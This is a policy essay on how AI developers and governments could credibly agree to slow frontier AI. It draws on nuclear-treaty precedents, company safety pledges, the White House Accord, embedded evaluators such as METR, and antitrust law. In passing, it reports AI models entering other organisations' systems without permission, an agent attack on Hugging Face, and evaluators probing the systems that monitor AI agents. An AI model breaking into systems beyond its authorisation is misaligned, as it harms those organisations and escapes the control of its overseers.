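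A country in the lead may be able to make a larger first move than people assume without losing its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind American ones, and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. If the Americans slowed, the Chinese would have fewer new models and proven methods to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it. That could change if Chinese AI systems began to do most of their own research.

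If this is right, an American first move is safer but less persuasive, because a state that only wants to look restrained could also make a concession that gives up little. A rival that slows down because it has less to copy has not committed to restraint either.

### Pledges that wait for others

A conditional pledge takes effect only when enough others have joined, so nobody has to go first. Suppose each of five developers would lose 2 units of value by slowing, but each one that slows gives all five, itself included, a safety benefit worth 0.8 units each. A developer that slows alone ends up 1.2 units worse off, but if all five slow, each ends up 2 units better off. A developer can therefore safely promise to slow if the other four do.

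Choosing the threshold is hard. If the pledge takes effect when three have signed, the signatories get 0.4 each and the two outsiders get 2.4, so everyone would rather stay outside. If it needs all five, no one can profit by staying out, but a single refusal blocks it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it. The United States and China are among those that never have, and thirty years later the treaty was still not in force.

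Conditional pledges remove the fear of acting alone, but not the temptation to cheat afterwards. Once all five developers have slowed, one that secretly speeds up saves 2 and loses only 0.8, so these pledges need verification as much as any other design does.

The condition can also be an event, such as a model failing a test for dangerous capabilities. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that whenever this happens, the model's developer should pause the relevant work and notify the other developers, who should pause similar work too. Nobody resumes until adequate safeguards are in place. Because they all stop, the developer that reports a danger does not fall behind for reporting it. It still loses time and money, which gives it some reason not to look very hard, so outsiders should probably run the tests. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues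 likewise want thresholds set in advance. If automated AI research crossed one, companies would get incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work.

### Inspect first or slow first

In another design, the parties let each other inspect what they have before either limits anything. This gives them the baseline they need to tell whether a later reduction is real, and it tests the inspectors while a mistake would still do little harm.

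Many AI researchers want at least the tools for a slowdown to come first. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reprints a July 2026 letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to pace AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China*, Catherine Thorbecke argues that trust between Washington and Beijing is unrealistic and that their talks should aim for mutual visibility, where each side knows what the other fears about AI and what it is doing about it. This is much less than inspection, and so easier to get.

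The opposite case is for slowing down first, because verification tools will take too long to build. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes an immediate slowdown to buy time to develop verification against secret development, independent assessment and shared monitoring of incidents, with binding rules to follow. Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the consultancy Gladstone AI, does not expect calm negotiation to produce either sequence. He told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that a deadly AI accident would probably drive Trump and Xi to a direct deal, and that the technology to verify China's compliance does not yet exist.

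If both sides slow AI development before inspections begin, each must rely on a promise that nobody can check. Starting with inspections would expose secrets before either side has received anything in return, which is the transparency dilemma again. A workable first agreement would probably limit only what satellites and existing evaluators can already see, while engineers build the tools to verify the rest. Harris's prediction is a reason to start building those tools early, since leaders in a crisis could use only what already existed.

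### North Korea, 1994

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed in October 1994, combined several of these designs. North Korea would freeze its plutonium reactor and reprocessing plant at Yongbyon and stop building two larger reactors. In return, an American-led consortium would deliver 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and build, by a target date of 2003, two power reactors less suited to making bomb material.

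North Korea's freeze came first, with international inspectors on site, and the most difficult steps came last. North Korea had to account fully for its past plutonium only after a significant part of the reactor project was complete, but before the key nuclear components arrived. It did not have to finish dismantling its old plants until the new reactors were ready.

The early steps held for eight years, during which Yongbyon produced no new plutonium, but the later ones fell behind schedule. Republicans hostile to the deal won control of Congress weeks after the signing, oil often arrived late, and builders did not pour the first reactor's foundations until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of secretly pursuing uranium enrichment, a second route to a bomb that the inspectors at Yongbyon could not see. The consortium stopped the oil shipments. North Korea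 expelled the inspectors in December, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

Analysts still dispute whether North Korea meant to cheat from the start or hedged because the United States was slow. Either way, the deal left its largest exchange until the end, so both sides had years to doubt that it would happen. That exchange would also have required each side to give up most of its remaining leverage. North Korea had kept its spent fuel in the country, so it could resume making plutonium within months.

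### Iran, 2015

Negotiators with Iran began with smaller steps. Under an interim deal that took effect in January 2014, Iran halted its most sensitive nuclear work and received $4.2 billion of its frozen money in eight instalments over six months. Two of the instalments depended on Iran's progress in diluting its most highly enriched uranium.

The full agreement, between Iran and six powers including the United States and China, followed in July 2015. Iran had to act first. It removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges, shipped out some 11 tonnes of enriched uranium and filled the core of a reactor with concrete. American officials estimated that this lengthened Iran's breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The other parties lifted most of their nuclear sanctions only in January 2016, after inspectors had confirmed these steps.

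The deal also had an unusual penalty, known as snapback. Any participant could complain to the UN Security Council of serious non-performance, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not shield Iran with their own vetoes, as they could against an ordinary sanctions resolution.

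However, snapback protected only one side. In 2018 President Trump withdrew from the deal and restored American sanctions, although inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Iran had made concessions that would take time to reverse, while the United States could reverse its own with a signature and faced no penalty for leaving. A year later, Iran began to exceed the limits in announced steps to put pressure on the remaining parties.

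The deal had a last-step problem too, because the snapback power was due to expire on 18 October 2025. By that summer, Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites and Iran had restricted inspections. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August and offered to extend the deadline if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington. They reached no agreement, and the sanctions returned a month later. Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid. In November, Iran renounced a September arrangement to restore inspections. By mid-2026, the United States and Israel had gone to war with Iran (The Standard, *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*).

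The snapback mechanism worked as its designers intended, but it didn't restore the limits on Iran's nuclear program that it was meant to protect. A penalty deters while the target still has something to gain from the deal, and most of Iran's gains had disappeared in 2018. An AI agreement that copied snapback would need to make it also apply to the party most able to walk away.

### A ladder for governments

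Amodei's September essay described four levels of agreement for governments. The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists them from most feasible to most difficult. The last two columns below are a rough judgement based on the limits of verification in 2026.

| Level | What governments would agree | Gain from secretly breaking it | Could a rival check? |
|---|---|---|---|
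| 1 | Ban narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons | Small for most states | Hardly |
| 2 | Test models before release, perhaps through a global standards body | Moderate | Mostly for public models, but not for secret ones |
| 3 | Set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement | Large | No |
| 4 | Pause, or substantially limit the overall rate of AI development | Largest | Only at large, known sites |

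As an order of political difficulty this is plausible. As an order in time, it has several weaknesses.

The first level may teach the parties little about each other. In 2024, the United States and China agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons, but neither appears to have wanted it to. Keeping such a promise is poor evidence that a government would keep one it was tempted to break. The second level is more useful because shared testing would give inspectors the experience and access they would need for the third.

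The later levels of an agreement also get harder to reach while the parties work through the earlier ones. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet. The first talks on limiting strategic arms took two and a half years to produce an agreement. If governments finish each level before starting the next, they may not reach the speed limit until AI systems are already improving themselves too quickly for inspectors to respond.

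Amodei compares the speed limit to Cold War caps on missiles, and argues that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. Aditya Sinha objects in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* (The New Indian Express) that satellites could count missiles, whereas nobody can measure a rate of self-improvement from outside. Sinha is right about today's technology. A complete halt to large training runs (the fourth level) would give inspectors a simpler rule than a speed limit (the third), because any such run would be a breach, while a speed limit requires them to measure how fast permitted work is going. The fourth level may therefore be easier to check than the third, though harder to agree on.

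Governments could sign the easy agreements first while preparing for the hard ones now. Verification for the third level needs the most time, so work on it should begin before talks on the first level are over. Amodei's plan does not rule this out, and he says its three broad steps, the last of which is coordination with other governments, need not come strictly in order. However, he does not treat the highest level as a goal. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

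### Would early steps lock in an American lead?

Chinese officials and state media rejected the September essay within days. The commerce ministry called it proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. China Daily compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The industry analyst Ma Jihua said in Global Times' *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* that a leader that finds it harder to stay ahead wants everyone else to slow down.

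TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* quotes Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei as wanting to keep democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". He also wants Washington to keep advanced chips from China. In The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asks what cooperation would look like if the United States wanted China's help on safety while restricting its computing power.

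How much of the leader's advantage a slowdown would preserve depends on its form. Suppose the leader is 6 units of capability ahead and gains 1 unit a month, while the follower gains 1.2. The follower will catch up in 30 months. If both halve their speed, catching up will take 60 months. If both slow to the same limit of 0.5 units a month, the gap will never close. A ceiling on capability would instead erase the lead, because the leader would have to stop there while the follower caught up. China, as the follower, therefore has reason to prefer a ceiling, while the United States, as the leader, has reason to prefer a speed limit.

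The naval treaty of 1922 shows what can happen when an agreement fixes the parties' ranking. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States. Japan accepted this partly in return for a promise that the other two would not build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific. But the ratio became a grievance in Japan, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

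Still, China would not necessarily be the one catching up. Global Times cites a gap of only 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models, which, if accurate, leaves little lead to lock in. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power and China 15%, according to The Korea Times. If automated research depends heavily on computing power, an unrestricted race could widen the gap, and a limit on self-improvement would protect China from that. The objection applies most to a general slowdown and least to bans on particular uses, which barely affect who is ahead.

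Chinese experts have left some room for a narrower agreement. According to The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, the government adviser Gao Wen said at a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", but that restrictions should target systems able to rewrite their own goals. An official Chinese safety framework published in September lists recursive self-improvement among its concerns.

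A follower that agrees to slow down will want something in return. Access to rented computing power would suit a staged agreement, since the United States could grant a little more after each verified step. But Amodei has asked the US government to crack down on China's remote access to foreign data centres. If the United States rules out this concession, it will have to find another that China values as much.

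## What AI companies have promised, and how firmly

Companies have been making promises about slowing AI since 2018, while governments are still debating whether to slow it at all. How far a rival can rely on such a promise depends on what triggers it, who checks compliance, who can change it, and what happens if the company breaks it.

| Promise | What triggers it | Who checks | Who can change it | What a breach costs |
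|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter pledge, 2018 | A careful rival comes close to AGI | Nobody | OpenAI | Reputation |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | A model crosses a danger threshold that its developer chose | Mainly the developer | Each developer, with public reasons | Reputation |
| Company safety policies, from 2023 | A model gains a listed dangerous capability | The developer, with some outside review | The developer | Reputation, and a modest fine in California |
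| White House Accord, 2026 | Nothing; it always applies | Auditors that the company picks | The signatories | Reputation, and perhaps a federal deception case |
| Embedded evaluators, 2026 | Nothing; they stay on site | The evaluators | The company, subject to its agreement with them | Public criticism |

### A promise to help a rival

The most drastic of these promises is in OpenAI's 2018 charter. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first, and to help that project. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI would settle the details case by case.

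If OpenAI kept this promise, the leading project could take more time over safety, because it would have one fewer competitor behind it. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was likely enough to succeed. If its executives said the rival's chance was 45%, OpenAI would have no obligation to it, and nobody could prove that they believed it was 55%. The rival would also have trouble enforcing the promise in court, since it had given nothing in return.

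OpenAI made the pledge alone, so the pledge could end a race only if OpenAI was losing. If a competitor had made a matching promise, whichever company fell behind would have joined the other.

OpenAI still presented the pledge as evidence of sound motives. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* mentions the pledge, along with a cap on shareholders' returns, as part of an attempt to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. OpenAI abolished the cap when it restructured in 2025. In April 2026 it published new principles that did not include the pledge (Euronews, 2026).

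Altman had written on his blog that month that AGI "makes people do crazy things" and that the remedy was to share the technology widely. OpenAI had a respectable argument for dropping the pledge, since two leading developers joining forces would concentrate control. The timing is harder to defend, because OpenAI risked little by making the pledge in 2018, when nobody was close to AGI. By 2026 one of its strongest rivals was Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded to put more emphasis on safety, and OpenAI might have had to keep its promise.

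### Stopping at a threshold

Most later promises depend on what a company's own models can do. In an if-then commitment, a company pledges to take a stated precaution, or stop, if a stated dangerous capability appears. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help an amateur make a biological weapon, it won't release the model until it can block such requests. The nonprofit METR outlined this kind of policy in September 2023 under the name "responsible scaling policy", and Anthropic adopted one the same month.

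In May 2024, sixteen companies accepted a common set of safety commitments at a summit in Seoul. The companies included Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from the United States and Zhipu from China. The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains one very strong commitment, which is not to develop or deploy a model at all if the company cannot keep the model's risks below its thresholds.

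Each company sets its own risk thresholds, although it should take advice from its government and others it trusts. Two developers could therefore build equally dangerous models, and only the one with the lower threshold would have to stop. A company may also change its approach as the science develops, provided it publishes its reasons, and it can withhold some commercially sensitive details.

The signatories promised to publish their safety policies by a summit in France in February 2025. That month, METR listed eight companies that had published one. Even allowing for omissions from the list, several signatories missed the deadline, and the commitments set no penalty for doing so.

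A California law that took effect in January 2026 gives these policies some legal force. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, which is about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year. A developer can also change its framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

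### If a rival is careless

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have each made some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards ("we may adjust our requirements") if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would still have to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

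Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures described there "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones. It reasoned that some precautions do society little good unless every developer with a comparable model takes them. Guarding one company's model weights, for example, achieves little if a thief can steal an equally capable model elsewhere.

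Anthropic made the strongest promise, committing in its 2023 policy to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safeguards. In February 2026 it replaced that pledge with a policy that separates the precautions it will take alone from those it recommends to the whole industry. Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It still promises to delay development in some circumstances, chiefly when it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

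There is a good case for such clauses. In an assurance game, a company has reason to keep a promise to be careful as long as others are careful, but no reason to keep a promise to slow down whatever happens. The clause may also discourage developers from being the first to relax their safeguards, because they can expect rivals to follow.

The opposing view is that competition is the main reason anyone would break a safety promise, so these clauses release developers from the promise exactly when it is needed. Suppose five developers each have an independent 10% chance of abandoning their safeguards in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is 41%. If one did, the clauses would give the other four an excuse to relax, whereas unconditional promises, if the other four kept them, would leave most of the industry still careful.

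OpenAI's conditions limit the damage but may not prevent it. If one developer's careless system creates a 5% risk of catastrophe, and each of the other four developers would add 1 percentage point by relaxing its safeguards, each can call its own contribution small even though together they would raise the risk to 9%.

Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. When two developers are almost level, each may sincerely doubt that it is in the lead, and then neither has to delay. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, rivals are also most tempted to drop precautions when they are this close.

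A company's safety promise probably has to depend on what its rivals do, because a company that expects to be the only careful one is unlikely to keep its promise for long. The current clauses are weak mainly because each company decides for itself whether a rival has lapsed. They would be firmer if an outside assessor had to confirm the lapse, and if the company had to restore its safeguards once the rival did. A joint promise might be firmer still, though an agreement to slow down together could raise antitrust problems.

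### The White House Accord

By September 2026 the American government was under pressure to respond to security failures involving AI companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four cases, reported by Anthropic, in which the company's models entered other organisations' systems without permission, as well as incidents disclosed by Meta and OpenAI. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

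The accord has four layers of controls. Each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unauthorised hacking, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. It should also bring in an independent outside auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the whole process.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" put the four layers in place. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official who negotiated national security agreements with companies says government lawyers would strike out both words because nobody can prove a breach of them. The word "will" appears only where the companies promise to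 hold regular meetings on standards.

The signatories of the "super intelligence" accord say their companies "are committed to doing" what it describes, in a passage quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. But it is hard to say what would count as failing to do it. The accord sets no deadlines and names no auditors, as AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* reports that companies need not publish what their auditors find.

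AI Central argues that every signatory already had all four layers. If so, the accord requires no new restraint and gives rivals little reason for confidence. The signatories wrote that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. AI Central suspects them of drafting rules that smaller competitors could not afford to follow.

According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said it was a significant step that every major American lab had accepted several layers of audits. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

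The accord might still have some indirect legal force. American law prohibits companies from deceiving consumers, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat a broken public promise as deception. A company that told customers an independent auditor was checking its models, when none was, could face an FTC case.

The FTC has used this power to enforce privacy promises. Facebook accepted an order in 2012 to settle charges that it had broken its privacy promises, then paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 for violating the order. The FTC usually responds to a first deception only with an order, and the largest penalties come if the company violates it.

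Vague promises are much harder to enforce this way. The FTC could show that a company had no auditor, but it would struggle to show that the company's leaders did not "believe" it should have one. A company also does not necessarily deceive anyone by openly using an escape clause it published in advance. Because precise promises carry more legal risk, a company's lawyers have a reason to keep its promises vague.

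Enforcement also depends on who runs the FTC. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into possible unfair or deceptive practices at several AI companies, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). But the investigation grew out of the recent break-ins and began before the companies signed the accord. Ferguson has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to win regulations that keep out competitors, so he may have little interest in punishing a company for failing to slow down.

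Former FTC chair Lina Khan wants Congress to act. In ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026), she calls self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure".

### Letting evaluators in

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

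Anthropic's independent evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the company's models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic fears leaks about the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have fewer rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

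In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It explained in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that each would work within an agreed scope and publish independently, but that OpenAI could redact confidential information and request delays. METR therefore works with both companies. If they ever agreed to slow down, METR might be able to check them against the same standard without revealing either company's secrets to the other.

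Evaluators make secret cheating harder, but they cannot stop work that worries them. A company could also end the arrangement, though that would at least serve as a public warning, as North Korea's expulsion of inspectors did in 2002.

### The test of METR's November report

METR's report of 5 November 2026 shows what outside access can reveal and what a company can still withhold. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It saw data on computing power and results from unreleased models, and interviewed key staff.

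METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was very uncertain, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

A rival would need this kind of information during a slowdown. Amodei had publicly called for slower progress while METR was at work, and outsiders could now see that Anthropic was speeding up. Access to unreleased models also raised the estimate of the speed-up. Anthropic's technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model had put it at 1.7 times, but METR's benchmark estimate was 1.9 times because it included newer models. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group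 says* recounts that METR found, in a separate review, that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's statement that Anthropic's redactions to a report of about 100 pages removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose whether they relied on redacted material, but readers have to trust METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

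Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

That is a strong argument, because publishing those details could accelerate the race that evaluators are supposed to help slow. But a company hiding embarrassing evidence would make the same argument, and the public cannot tell which redactions were necessary. thezvi suggests that Congress should obtain the full report, so that someone outside the company could judge the redactions without making the redacted details public.

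McCandlish added that this work was separate from the embedded evaluators, whose agreement allows only narrow redactions. The November report therefore tests outside access under broad redaction rights. A critical report under the October terms would test those terms better.

The report also bore on an if-then commitment in Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration in AI progress. METR's Ajeya Cotra thought the company had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Outsiders could challenge Anthropic's reading of the threshold, but Anthropic still decided whether it had been met.

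### Can evaluators be independent?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators, which makes experts doubt how independent the reviews can be. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill for access may hesitate to criticise it. Reuters reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

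Suppose there is a 20% chance that a company is breaking its promise, and that its evaluator would detect a breach 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the evaluator reports every breach it finds, a clean report lowers the chance of a breach to about 5%. If the evaluator keeps quiet about half of the breaches it finds to keep its role, a clean report lowers the chance only to 13%.

METR's best answer to doubts about its independence is its record. Donors fund it, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and credits to use them. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because a staff survey that Anthropic cited revealed little about the overall risk. Anthropic later gave METR more access. METR staff have also spent weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic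 and OpenAI use to monitor their AI agents, and announced that they had found new weaknesses in both companies' systems.

This is good evidence about METR, but it does not stop a company from choosing a more compliant evaluator next time. In October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about redactions. Those rules would help with any evaluator, though it would be safer still if someone other than the company chose the evaluator.

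The evaluation team's small size is another limitation. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. Krell replies that those banks get whole teams, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for regulators that can order a bank to stop what it is doing, and METR has no such power over Anthropic.

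Evaluators may also create new ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. According to AI Central, the FTC plans to demand information from METR as well as from the companies. That could give the evaluators' findings more force, but companies may tell evaluators less if they expect regulators to obtain whatever the evaluators learn.

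## Why rival companies struggle to sign a binding slowdown

American developers could sign a contract to slow down, with a penalty for cheating, but competitors that agree to hold back their products may be breaking antitrust law, whose purpose is to keep them competing. Such a contract might make a company slow down, which evaluators cannot do. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of 2 was enough to make restraint the better choice.

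### The proposal to pace the frontier

This legal problem became urgent on 12 September 2026, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted to slow down because AI systems were increasingly speeding up work on their own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown him what a more capable group of agents might do. He thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023, because models were too weak to show the behaviour that safety researchers most need to study. He argues that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger.

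The plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Holland & Knight explains that companies might limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they carry out, or their use of AI to improve AI. Third, the governments of those countries seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step.

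Amodei knew that parts of the second step might be unlawful. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, he wanted the government to mediate between the companies, or at least to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Such a waiver would let the companies discuss a slowdown but not agree to one.

In his second essay, published on 30 November, he proposed five principles for legislation on companies at or near the frontier. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes them in detail.

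| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assessments before release, and also when a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally; disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or approved outsiders, with power to stop training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Embedded evaluators | Employee-like access for independent assessors |
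| Waiting period | About 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help improve the next one |
| Standards that rise with capability | Power to stop training or deployment if safety and security are too weak for what a model can do |

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed the rules. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but worries that a company could game its risk assessments and that audits might have no consequences. The power to stop training would give audits consequences if officials could say in advance what counts as an unacceptable risk and were willing to act on it.

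Anthropic also postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic said it would use the time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. Small-scale research continued. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. It said it would wait longer if the improvements were not good enough by January.

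According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because America's frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. By that standard it is a real concession, but it is smaller compared with Anthropic's recent acceleration. If the company is improving its models twice as fast as before, as METR estimated, six weeks of work at the new pace after the delay would bring it back to where its old pace would have taken it.

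Investors did not clearly penalize Anthropic for waiting. Its shares rose 5% on the day of the announcement, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), though the stock had been volatile and other news may have moved it.

### What its rivals endorsed

The heads of three competing developers welcomed the September essay within hours. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they endorsed "variations" of the proposal, and these differed substantially.

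Altman went furthest. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he agreed with the call to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Two days later he said that AI progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". He did not say how much slower, or whether OpenAI would slow down if others did not. OpenAI had argued earlier, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, that democratic processes rather than any single company should determine the pace of AI innovation.

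Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok chatbot, wrote that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little to address Amodei's first worry, since a developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward and connected it to an industry-wide standards body he had proposed in July. This account comes from the complaint in a later lawsuit, as summarised in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026). A standards body could require every developer to run the same safety tests without limiting how fast any of them develops AI.

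Altman's promise about evaluators was the only specific one. One of the three men had endorsed slower progress, another withholding releases, and the third common standards, but none of these statements included a limit, a start date or a penalty.

### The legal trap

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits contracts and conspiracies in restraint of trade. Since almost any contract restrains trade a little, American courts apply the ban only to unreasonable restraints. They treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or limiting output, as illegal in themselves ("per se"), without examining their effects. They judge most other agreements case by case under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

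Holland & Knight warns that a court could classify a pacing agreement as a limit on output. If the court saw the agreement as a "naked" restriction, one with no purpose except to reduce competition, arguments about safety would be unlikely to save it. In 1990 the Supreme Court condemned a boycott by lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused new court-appointed cases until the city paid them more for defending poor people. It did so even though higher fees might have given those defendants better lawyers.

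A pacing agreement might also fail under case-by-case review, known as the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cut-price engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. It held that the rule of reason concerns an agreement's effect on competition and does not allow the argument that competition itself is dangerous. Developers defending a slowdown would be making much the same argument.

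Officials have also punished competitors for holding back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete over pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI developers would have a more sympathetic case because they would be delaying a riskier product rather than a safer one. But European law expressly forbids agreements that limit technical development, so an American waiver would not fully protect companies that also sell in Europe.

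Courts generally refuse to enforce a contract that violates antitrust law. If two developers sign a slowdown agreement with a penalty of 2 and one cheats, the other may be unable to collect, and racing alone is then worth 4 again. Signing is also dangerous, because the precise terms that make the promise believable to a rival would be excellent evidence for prosecutors and for customers, who can claim three times their losses.

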